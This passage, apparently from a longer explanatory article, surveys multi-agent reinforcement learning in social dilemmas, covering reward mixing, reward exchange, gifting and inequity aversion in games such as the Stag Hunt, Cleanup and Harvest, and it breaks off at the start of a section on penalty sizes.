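# Inequity aversion, empathy and altruistic gradients in multi-agent learning, and how selfish agents exploit them

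## Social dilemmas and agents that count the returns of others

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. When every agent learns only from its own reward, the group often settles on behaviour that leaves all its members worse off than they could have been, just as a fishing fleet can deplete the fish stocks it depends on. Game theorists call this a social dilemma, a game in which all players do better if all cooperate than if all defect, but each player gains by defecting or fears being the only cooperator.

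Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to avoid these outcomes by building agents that count the returns of others as well as their own. Some learn partly from a partner's reward, some receive a penalty when returns are unequal, an idea from behavioural economics, and some use a different learning update. Avoiding these outcomes is harder when the group also contains a selfish agent, which learns from its own reward alone, because behaviour that helps a cooperative agent can also help one that gives nothing back.

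### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt

The smallest social dilemmas have two players with two moves each. The payoffs below come from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues. The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player who chooses the row, and the second is the partner's.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
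|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag Hunt | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is always the better reply. It yields 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

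The Stag Hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A player whose partner cooperates gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is stable once reached. Cooperating is also risky, since a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. With these payoffs, cooperating has the higher expected payoff only if the partner cooperates more than half the time.

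Leibo and colleagues define a social dilemma using four payoffs: R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector; and T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P) and better than being exploited (R > S). It must also be better than taking turns at defecting on each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

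### Why independent learners defect

At each time step, a reinforcement learner observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its individual return is the total reward it collects over an episode, one complete run of the game. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. They calculate each action's "advantage", which is how much better the outcome was than the agent's own value estimate predicted. They then make actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Q-learning, the other common family, estimates the return that each action will bring in each situation and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate.

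In independent learning, each agent runs such an algorithm on its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, since the agents don't reason about how the others learn.

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma without any memory of earlier rounds, one cooperating with probability p and its partner with probability q. From the table, the first agent's expected payoff is 1 − p + 3q. A policy gradient follows the slope of this payoff in p, the only quantity the agent controls, and that slope is −1 whatever the partner does, so p falls to zero. The partner learns the same way, and both end with a payoff of 1. The partner's cooperation has the largest effect on the agent's payoff, through the term 3q, but doesn't affect the agent's update.

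In the Stag Hunt the expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q + 2pq, with slope 2q − 1 in p. Two learners converge to mutual cooperation if both start above one half, and to mutual defection if both start below it. Memory allows other strategies, such as conditional cooperation (cooperating only as long as the other side does), but independent learners have to find them by chance through exploration.

In longer games, delayed consequences also make learning harder. An agent that takes the last fruit from a tree gets its reward at once, but the loss comes much later and affects everyone, so the agent may never learn that taking the fruit caused the loss.

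Selfish learners do not always end up in conflict. In Gathering, a game built by Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of play for a while. Independent Q-learners used the beam heavily when apples were scarce and less when they were plentiful. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in this game, apparently because hitting a moving rival is difficult to learn. In Wolfpack, a hunting game where the difficult skill is working together, larger networks led to more cooperation. The outcome therefore depends on how hard each behaviour is to learn as well as on the payoffs.

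That work dates from 2017, and newer algorithms have not removed the basic failure. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained independent agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. In one of their games, some players must pull a lever, losing 1 point of reward, so that others can leave through a door and earn 10. Plain PPO agents never learned to pull the lever.

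### Sequential social dilemmas and the Schelling diagram

In Gathering, a player cooperates or defects to varying degrees through a long run of movements and shots, not through a single action. Leibo and colleagues therefore introduced the sequential social dilemma, a social dilemma played over many time steps in which cooperation and defection are learned policies. To test whether a game qualifies, they trained peaceful and aggressive policies, matched them against each other, entered the average returns in a two-by-two table and checked whether they satisfied the inequalities for R, P, S and T.

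Such a table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replaced it with a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The horizontal axis shows k, the number of other players who cooperate. One curve, C(k), gives the payoff to a player who cooperates alongside them, and the other, D(k), gives the payoff to a player who defects. A game with N players is a sequential social dilemma if:

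- everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting, C(N−1) > D(0);
- everyone cooperating beats being the lone cooperator, C(N−1) > C(0);
- defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the cooperator's line runs from 0 to 3 and the defector's from 1 to 4, so the defector's line is always higher. For the Stag Hunt, the cooperator's line runs from 0 to 4 and the defector's from 1 to 3, so the lines cross in the middle.

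Researchers cannot derive these curves on paper for a game with moving agents and growing fruit, so they estimate them by training agents. Hughes and colleagues forced agents into one role or the other by altering the environment, such as by removing some agents' ability to do the group's work. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine fast-running test environments, also uses Schelling diagrams to confirm that its games are dilemmas.

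### Cleanup and Harvest

Two games that Hughes and colleagues used, sometimes called Clean Up and Commons Harvest, have become the standard tests. In both, five agents move around a grid, and each gets a reward of 1 for every apple it eats. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself. It can also fire a fining beam, which subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the reward of an agent it hits.

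Cleanup is a public goods game in which apples grow in a field, and they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map. At each time step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 per cent of the water. At that point the river is saturated and no new apples appear. Each episode starts with the river saturated, so nobody can eat until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent cannot harvest while it cleans, as *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) points out. If some agents clean, each of the others does better by staying in the field.

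In Harvest, agents must limit how many apples they pick to sustain the supply, but they don't have to do any other work. The chance that an apple grows back in an empty spot depends on how many apples remain within a distance of two: 0.05 per time step with three or more, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and zero with none. If the agents pick a patch bare, it never recovers. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, which is long enough for a greedy group to destroy its supply.

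*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes Cleanup as "asymmetric provision" and Harvest as "symmetric restraint". In Cleanup, a few cleaners can feed the whole group, which leaves open who does the cleaning. In Harvest, every agent faces the same temptation to pick apples at every tree, and other agents can take any apple that one agent spares.

Papers use different versions of these games, so their raw scores are rarely comparable. Mohamed and colleagues put seven agents in Harvest, while *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* has ten in Cleanup. Some versions of Harvest replace the fine with a time-out beam that removes the target from play for a while. According to *Gossip Agents* (2026), selfish learners in the time-out version can end up preserving the apples because they remove rivals with the beam, which leaves fewer agents to eat them. A healthy stock of apples is therefore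 weak evidence of restraint.

The usual summary of a group's performance is its collective return, the sum of all individual returns. Dividing this by the number of agents gives the per-capita return. Neither figure shows how earnings or work are divided among the agents. In a five-agent Cleanup experiment by Mohamed and colleagues, agents whose reward rose with the others' earnings produced 1,530 apples per episode, the most of any method tested. But the poorest agent earned nothing for the whole run, and the two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning.

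### The trouble with a group reward

An obvious remedy is to reward every agent with the collective return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two payoffs add up to 2 + 2p + 2q, which rises with either agent's cooperation, so both learn to cooperate.

In larger groups, it is harder for an agent to tell how its own actions affected its reward. If an agent receives the average of a hundred agents' rewards, collecting an apple raises its reward by only a hundredth of the apple's value, and the actions of the other ninety-nine agents change that reward too. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proves that the information such a reward carries about the team's behaviour shrinks towards zero as the team grows. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) shows that, in a deliberately simple cooperative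 game, the probability that a policy-gradient step goes in the right direction falls exponentially with the number of agents.

Radke and colleagues also showed that sharing rewards within a team can help agents discover useful work that earns no direct reward, since a cleaner receives part of what the eaters collect. In their Cleanup experiments, the shared reward was highest in teams of two or four agents, with half cleaning and half eating, and it tended to fall in larger teams. With six agents, three became cleaners, but two of them worked the same stretch of river. Crowding may explain some of the decline, because the reward was measured per capita and the field did not grow with the team. The policies also became more random as teams grew, which is more direct evidence that agents could not tell what their own actions achieved.

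Hughes and colleagues also raise the "lazy agent" problem, in which an agent stops exploring because its mistakes would disrupt a teammate that already earns reward for both.

Radke and colleagues note that the standard techniques for assigning credit within a team require a fully cooperative population, access to every agent's learning algorithm and a separate training phase. A designer who controls all the agents can meet those conditions. But competing car manufacturers, an example from Mohamed and colleagues, have no reason to make their cars report their objectives to one another.

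An agent that learned from the sum of both players' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma will cooperate whatever its partner does, because cooperating raises the sum by 2. If its partner is selfish and defects, the agent earns 0 and the partner earns 4.

### Where concern for others can enter

Alternatively, each agent can have its own measured concern for others. Mohamed and colleagues distinguish two places where this concern can be added to a policy-gradient learner.

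One way to make an agent count the returns of others is to change its reward. The agent learns from its own reward plus a term that depends on how others fare, which changes both its value estimates and the advantages it computes from them. Reward mixing does this by giving a partner's reward a share of the agent's utility, while inequity aversion subtracts penalties for earning less or more than others. Empathic Q-learning, a similar method for value-based learners, blends another agent's estimated value into the learning target.

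The other place to add a social term is the gradient, the direction in which the update moves the policy. This can change the update without changing the environment's reward. Altruistic gradient adjustment, for example, adds a correction to the gradient of the collective return. When a social term is part of the weight on each action, it changes the expected update only if it depends on the action the agent took, because a bonus that is the same for every action cancels out.

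Most methods of either kind let agents read one another's rewards. That is easy to arrange in a simulation and rare outside one.

### Exploitation, free-riding and collapse

When a selfish agent joins a group of would-be cooperators, cooperation can go wrong in three ways. Telling them apart requires comparing the individual returns of both kinds of agent with the returns agents get when all cooperate and when all defect.

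| Outcome | Selfish agent's return | Helpers' return |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Above mutual cooperation | Below mutual defection |
| Free-riding | Above the helpers' | Still above mutual defection |
| Collapse of cooperation | Below mutual cooperation | Below mutual cooperation, because they have stopped helping |

Exploitation is easy to produce in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector gets 4 and the cooperator it defects against gets 0. Cleanup hardly allows it. If nobody cleans, everybody earns zero, and a cleaner cannot earn less than that unless agents use the beam. A lone cleaner among eaters does poorly but no worse than under mutual defection, so the eaters are free-riding rather than exploiting it. Harvest leaves more room for exploitation, because even an all-greedy group eats some apples before they run out, and a restrained agent among greedy ones may get less than it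 would in that group.

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed five different language models together in extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, which led to free-riding in the first game and collapse in the second. In Cleanup, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two other models almost stopped. The river stayed productive, but Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained most. In Harvest, Claude stopped leaving apples to regrow once it observed others taking them, and the orchard ran out about as fast as it did for the greedier models on their own. The study used only three random seeds per game, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

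Researchers do not always distinguish exploitation from a collapse of cooperation. Hughes and colleagues call their guilt-driven agents, which lose utility when they out-earn others, "quite exploitable" because cooperation required a population made up entirely of such agents. This shows that cooperation fails in a mixed group, which is consistent with collapse. To establish exploitation, they would need to show that a selfish agent earned more than it would under mutual cooperation, while the guilt-driven agents earned less than they would have by defecting along with everyone else.

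## Mixing a partner's reward into one's own

The simplest way to make an agent count the returns of others is to replace a fixed share of its reward with its partner's. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the utility

U = (1 − w) × own reward + w × partner's reward

The prosocial weight w is 0 for a selfish agent and 0.5 for one that weights both rewards equally. At w = 1, the agent ignores its own reward.

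Their motive was partly selfish. They imagined a designer who controls only one of several agents learning together, and asked whether that agent would earn more for itself in the long run if it cared about its partner. In the Stag Hunt, it often earns more.

### The threshold for hunting

In their version of the game, foraging for mushrooms pays the same whatever the partner does, while the stag gores anyone who hunts it alone. They varied the cost of hunting alone. With a payoff of −2 for the lone hunter, the game looks like this:

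| Stag Hunt | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Forage | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each player starts with an estimate p of the probability that its partner will hunt. It picks the action with the higher expected utility, then raises p if the partner hunted and lowers it if the partner foraged. A selfish player expects 2p − 2(1 − p) from hunting and 1 from foraging, so it hunts only if p is at least 0.75.

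At w = 0.5, hunting alone is worth −0.5 instead of −2, because the hunter's −2 is averaged with the forager's 1. Foraging while the partner hunts falls from 1 to −0.5, because the forager's reward now includes the partner's loss from being gored. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is worth 2p − 0.5(1 − p) and foraging is worth −0.5p + (1 − p). The two are equal at p = 0.375.

Write h for the payoff from hunting together, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the partner hunts and m for foraging together. The threshold is then

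p* = [(m − g) − w(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c)

which for the table above comes to 0.75 × (1 − w). Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in any game with h > c ≥ m > g, which they call a generalized Stag Hunt, raising either player's w enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both come to hunt. If both players start above their thresholds, both hunt, each sees the other hunting, and they carry on. If both start below, they forage for good. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on how quickly each revises its belief.

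If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both players begin above their thresholds in about 6 per cent of cases when both are selfish, 16 per cent when one has w = 0.5, and 39 per cent when both do.

When w reaches (m − g)/(c − g), the agent hunts whatever it believes its partner will do. A selfish partner that learns will eventually join it, since hunting is the best reply to a hunter. With the payoffs above, the threshold is w = 1, so an agent with w = 0.5 can still forage if it thinks its partner is unlikely to hunt. In the milder Stag Hunt of the previous section, where a forager earns 3 if its partner hunts and 1 if not, w = 1/3 is enough.

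Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of policy-gradient learners on the game, with w set to 0 or 0.5. They avoided higher weights because an agent that weights its partner's reward above its own may give up reward even when doing so lowers the pair's total. One prosocial agent in a pair worked almost as well as two, although some pairs still ended up foraging.

Changing the learning update, rather than the reward, can also make cooperation easier to reach. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) compares ordinary policy gradients in a Stag Hunt with an update that takes the partner's learning into account. On a grid of 441 starting policies, ordinary learners reached mutual cooperation from 27.0 per cent and opponent-aware learners from 42.6 per cent. The gain came from starting policies near the boundary between those that lead to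 cooperation and those that do not.

### Networks, weak links and longer games

In larger groups, the effect of one prosocial agent depends on who plays with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star-shaped network, the four outer agents play only with the central one. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group came to hunt. In a fully connected network, one prosocial agent had little effect. It is only one of each other agent's four partners, so its hunting does little to reduce their risk.

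Prosocial weights failed in the weak-link game even when every player had them. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and each receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group minus a penalty for its own effort. All do best when everyone chooses full effort, but the groups coordinated poorly even with a high multiplier. The payoff structure may be the reason. When two players are tied for the lowest effort, neither can help anybody by raising its effort alone, so an agent that cares about the others has no more reason to try than a selfish one.

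The two-player games that followed lasted many time steps, and the agents learned from images of the board or screen. In Markov Stag Hunt, the players move around a five-by-five grid that also holds a stag and two plants. Picking a plant earns a player 1 point. Players who step on the stag together gain 5 points each, but a player who steps on it alone loses points. The stag always moves towards the nearest player.

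Another of the games is also called Harvest, but it is unrelated to the apple orchard game in the previous section. Plants appear young and later mature. A young plant gives 1 point to the player who picks it, and a mature one gives 2 points to both players. Both players score more if they both wait, but an impatient partner can take the young plants first.

One prosocial agent helped in Harvest but hardly at all in Markov Stag Hunt, and Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the difference to exploration. Players who move at random in Harvest often come across mature plants, so they discover that waiting is worthwhile, and once one player waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, a successful hunt requires the player who is not being chased to wander onto the stag at the right moment. More often the chased player steps on it alone and loses points, so even a prosocial agent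 learns to stay away. Two prosocial agents did better, because each had a reason to hunt so that the other would not get gored.

The remaining two games reward players for keeping a joint streak going. In Escalation, they step onto a series of marked squares together, and if one leaves the path, the other receives a penalty that grows with the length of the streak. A version of the Atari game Pong similarly gives both players a point for every hit and penalizes one when the other misses. In both games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and the number of prosocial agents, since a pair can learn to cooperate for a little longer without discovering a completely different strategy.

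### When the partner does not follow

These results depend on a partner that gains by joining in. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in other social dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so any w above 0.25 makes the agent cooperate even with a defector. In a public goods game, a selfish player can benefit from prosocial players' contributions without contributing.

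A Stag Hunt is safer because a selfish partner earns more by hunting with the agent than by leaving it to hunt alone. But this doesn't protect the agent from a partner that doesn't learn. If the partner always forages, the agent earns 3 points less each time it hunts than it would by foraging, and with w = 0.5 it keeps hunting until its belief that the partner will hunt falls below 0.375. Peysakhovich and Lerer accept that selfish play is better against a partner that adapts too little, and they suggest considering conditional cooperation in games that are not Stag Hunts.

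Prosocial rewards, like a group reward, can slow learning because payoffs that an agent barely influences mostly add noise.

### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

The Prisoner's Dilemma needs a prosocial weight of just over a quarter. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) examined how much other games need by calculating how much of its own reward each player can keep.

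In their scheme, reward exchange, every player signs a contract to keep a share s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With n players, player i ends up with

s × own reward + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × sum of the others' rewards

For two players, this exchange creates the same incentives as a prosocial weight of 1 − s on both sides. But a player in the exchange actually receives part of its partner's reward, while a prosocial agent only values it.

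The symmetrical self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperating is a best choice whatever the others do. With the payoffs from the previous section, it is 3/4 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 for the Stag Hunt. It is also 2/3 for Chicken, a game in which each player does better by defecting if the other cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both.

Players in larger groups generally have to share more of their rewards. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1 and gives the others a total of 3, split equally. The self-interest level for n players is then 3/(n + 2), or 0.6 for three players and 0.25 for ten. In a larger group, each of the others gains less from any one player's cooperation, so each has less to share with that player.

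Sharing equally with everyone can also make players give away more reward than necessary. If the players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation helps only the next player, everyone can keep 3/4 of its reward, however large the circle is, as long as each gives the rest to the player whose cooperation helps it. Willis and colleagues call the largest share that players can keep with such targeted sharing the general self-interest level. They compute it by linear programming, and in their tests the running time roughly tripled with each added player, reaching 86 seconds for 17 players.

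Equal sharing can fail when a group needs some members to cooperate and others not to, as in Cleanup. Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which the total reward is highest when exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing leaves the players in identical positions, so they have no basis for choosing which one should not cooperate. If they agree on this beforehand, targeted transfers of reward solve the problem, but the players can keep only 3/11 of their rewards.

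Reward exchange also needs binding contracts and a currency that all players value equally. Even then, a player may refuse to sign. In Chicken, for example, a player who expects the other to give way can earn 4 without a contract but only 3 with one.

### The self-interest level in Cleanup and Harvest

For games played over many time steps, nobody can calculate the self-interest level from a payoff table. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore estimated it by training agents on seven-player versions of Cleanup and Harvest (here the apple-orchard game) and a five-player game called Externality Mushrooms.

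Training began with one PPO agent and added players one at a time, each learning only from its own reward. In Harvest, groups of two to four preserved the apples, but groups of five to seven stripped the trees. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the future loss from picking an apple, so it has less reason to hold back.

They then introduced reward exchange and lowered s in steps while continuing to train the same agents. The test was deliberately hard because the agents started with selfish habits. If agents abandon those habits at a given s, cooperation is probably the only stable outcome at that value. The estimate was the largest s at which the collective return was not statistically worse than the best observed.

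| Game | Self-interest level | Collective return at that level | Return at the next higher s tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.29 to 0.33 | 540 | 295 |
| Cleanup | 0.25 to 0.29 | 4,613 | 4,173 |

Agents did not have to weigh everyone's reward equally, which would mean keeping only a seventh (0.14) of their own reward. At the lower ends of these ranges, an agent weighs its own reward 2.5 times as heavily as any other agent's in Harvest and twice as heavily in Cleanup.

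The Harvest estimate rests on a clear jump in returns, but the Cleanup estimate is less certain. The difference between 4,173 and 4,613 had a p-value of 0.06, and Willis and colleagues counted anything below 0.1 as statistically worse. The more common cut-off of 0.05 would have made the estimate one step higher. Each setting had only five training runs, and Willis and colleagues note that more runs or longer training might change the results slightly.

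Externality Mushrooms is not a social dilemma by the paper's definition. Red mushrooms give 1 point to the eater, green ones give 2 points split among all five players, and blue ones give 3 points split among everyone except the eater. Exchanging rewards slightly reduced the total reward. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent benefits from eating green ones, because it gets a share when others eat the new growth. PPO agents placed straight into the full group never learned this and ate red mushrooms almost exclusively. Selfish-looking behaviour can therefore come from a failure to learn rather than from a conflict of interest.

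The threshold also depends on where training starts. In a separate test, agents that had learned each game alone, and so had no selfish habits towards others, also came to cooperate at an s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly, while fully selfish agents with the same background did not. The self-interest level therefore measures how much sharing it takes to get a group out of established selfish behaviour, and a group without that history may need less. Agents trained at the estimated level also did better than those trained on an equal share of the group's reward, perhaps because keeping more of their own reward made it easier to tell what their actions achieved.

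In Cleanup, one agent became a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples but received part of the reward for every apple the others ate. Prosocial weights can produce the same division of labour, as in the experiment by Mohamed and colleagues described earlier, but only reward exchange transfers reward to the cleaner.

### Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

A prosocial agent needs to know its partner's reward. Mohamed and colleagues removed this requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from its observations and actions. The agent then applies that model to another agent's situation to estimate how well the other is doing. In the lever-and-door game, for example, an agent that has left through the door can recognise that another agent benefits from doing so.

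They tried adding the estimates to the reward and, separately, using them to weight the policy update. For agents trained simply to help others do well, weighting the update worked better in the lever-and-door game and in Harvest, and about equally well in Cleanup. These agents got the best possible result in the lever-and-door game and twice the collective return of plain PPO in Harvest. Agents given the true rewards had a still higher collective return in Harvest, but one agent got almost all the extra apples.

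The method works best when the same events are rewarding for everyone. When two of five Cleanup agents valued apples twice as much as the rest, the others could not detect the difference, although the group still cooperated. Each agent also had to see what the others observed and did during training. This is less demanding than full access to their rewards, but still a strong requirement for agents that are strangers.

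### Gifts between selfish agents

In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) object that reward mixing assumes someone can force agents to be prosocial. This objection is stronger against giving a whole population prosocial weights than against Peysakhovich and Lerer's case, where a designer changes only one agent. Wang and colleagues kept every agent selfish but let each one give a fixed amount of its reward to the others along with its usual action.

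In a one-shot game, an agent that gives a gift loses reward and gets nothing back, so not giving is better whatever the others do. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that gifting does not change the game's stable outcomes in pure strategies. Gifting can still affect which of these outcomes the agents reach. The researchers trained Q-learning agents with neural networks on the Stag Hunt above, with the payoff for hunting alone set to −2, −6 or −10 and a gift of 10 points. The table shows how often 1,024 randomly initialised runs ended in mutual hunting.

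| Stag Hunt | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone pays −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone pays −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone pays −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Three players, −6 | 7.8% | 12.1% |
| Four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten repeated rounds, −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifting helped most when the penalty for hunting alone was large. It did slight harm when the penalty was small, possibly because the extra actions made exploration harder. Larger risks also required larger gifts. In a one-shot run that began with frequent gifts, the agents stopped giving as they learned and still ended up hunting together.

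Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the recipient's risk, but this cannot fully explain the results in the one-shot games. Both players act at the same time, so the recipient gets the gift whether it hunts or forages, and the gift does not change which action gives the higher reward. The benefit must come from how gifts alter learning, for example by changing how quickly agents abandon hunting early on.

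Even with gifts, about four out of five two-player runs ended in foraging. Gifting also requires a designer who can add actions to the environment. A selfish agent doesn't have to return a gift, so a generous agent among strangers still needs a way to protect itself.

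## Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

An inequity-averse agent loses utility when others earn more than it does (envy) and when it earns more than others (guilt). An agent with a prosocial weight, by contrast, values its partner's reward equally whether the partner is ahead or behind. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999) proposed the inequity-aversion model in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation* to explain why people share and punish in some experiments but behave selfishly in others.

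### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

If n players receive payoffs x₁ to xₙ, player i has the utility

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players. The first term is the player's own payoff. The second adds up how far each richer player is ahead and multiplies the total by the envy weight α. The third adds up the player's lead over each poorer player and multiplies it by the guilt weight β. Dividing by n − 1 turns the sums into averages, so inequality doesn't matter more just because the group is larger. Players compare themselves with everyone else but don't care about inequality among the others.

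Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. In a two-player game, someone who is ahead and has β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, they would be willing to throw the dollar away to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They set no upper limit on α, the weight on envy. Someone who is behind and has α = 4 will give up a dollar if this costs the other player at least 1.25 dollars.

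For a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, the payoffs become:

| Prisoner's Dilemma with inequity aversion | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 − 4α |
| Defect | 4 − 4β | 1 |

A player with β above 0.25 does better by cooperating if the partner cooperates, but defecting is better against a defector whatever the weights. Guilt therefore turns the game into a kind of Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. By contrast, an agent with a prosocial weight above 0.25 cooperates even with a defector.

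### Evidence from experiments with people

In the ultimatum game, one person offers another a share s of a sum of money, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 60 to 80 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, only 3 per cent were below 20 per cent, and responders often rejected low offers. Envy, weighted by α, can explain the rejections. Accepting less than half gives the responder a utility of s − α(1 − 2s), so rejecting is better if s is below α/(1 + 2α). That threshold is 20 per cent for α = 1/3 and 33 per cent for α = 1.

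Competition can make the same preferences irrelevant. In a market experiment that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, nine bidders each offered one responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder could accept or reject only the highest offer. After five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost the whole sum. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts this outcome for any values of α and β. No bidder can prevent inequality by offering less, because another bidder will win instead, so even an inequity-averse bidder prefers to win.

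Public goods experiments are closer to Cleanup. Each person decides how much money to put into a common pot, and everyone receives a fraction of each unit contributed. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt reviewed, 73 per cent of people contributed nothing in the final round. Fehr and Gächter let people pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions. About 80 per cent contributed everything in the final round, and most of the punishment came from contributors and fell on people who had given little.

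Envy makes the threat to punish credible. Suppose that it costs c to take 1 from a free-rider. The punisher loses c and falls behind the other contributors by the same amount, but the free-rider's lead shrinks by 1 − c. For a lone punisher in a group of n, this is worthwhile if

c < α / [(n − 1)(1 + α)]

Fehr and Schmidt show that when players can punish free-riders, one envious player can be enough to make everyone contribute, provided that this player also feels enough guilt to contribute when the others do. When nobody can punish, envy discourages contributing because contributors resent earning less than free-riders, and a few selfish players can end contributions altogether.

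To test the model across games, Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of weights that fitted the ultimatum game. They assumed that 30 per cent of people feel no envy, 30 per cent have α = 0.5, 30 per cent have α = 1, and 10 per cent have α = 4. Forty per cent have β above 0.5. With these weights, 61 per cent of randomly drawn groups of four could sustain full contributions with punishment, which they consider roughly consistent with the experiment. They admit that the test is crude, and it also depends on how people choose between equilibria, since a group that can sustain full contributions can also end up contributing nothing. They argue that full contribution is the natural choice because it is best for the group and treats everyone equally.

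Hughes and colleagues add that the evidence is mixed on whether people really mind being behind more than being ahead.

### From payoffs to traces of reward

The Fehr–Schmidt utility applies to games where each player receives one payoff at the end. In Cleanup and Harvest, agents collect apples one at a time and rarely eat at the same moment. If they compared rewards at each time step, every apple would cause guilt in the agent that ate it and envy in the others, even if everyone ate equally over the episode.

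Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a trace, a running total of its rewards that fades over time:

eⱼ(t) = γλ × eⱼ(t − 1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is agent j's reward at time t, γ is the discount factor that the learning algorithm applies to future rewards, and λ is an adjustable setting. At each step, the trace keeps a fraction γλ of its previous value and adds the new reward. Agent i then learns from

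uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Each agent can also observe everyone's trace, so its policy can depend on who is ahead.

Equation (3) in the paper contains an index error. In the second sum, agent i's trace has the subscript j, so the equation appears to compare two traces of agent j. The original utility makes clear that the comparison is between agent i's trace and agent j's. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), a later study of games in which agents have unequal opportunities, also describes the method as comparing agents' smoothed rewards.

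The earlier version of the paper, *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), differs more substantially. Its formula multiplies each trace by the agent's reward in the current step, so penalties arise only when an agent has just gained or lost reward. Both versions report the same best weights, so there is some doubt about which formula produced the results.

### The size of the penalties

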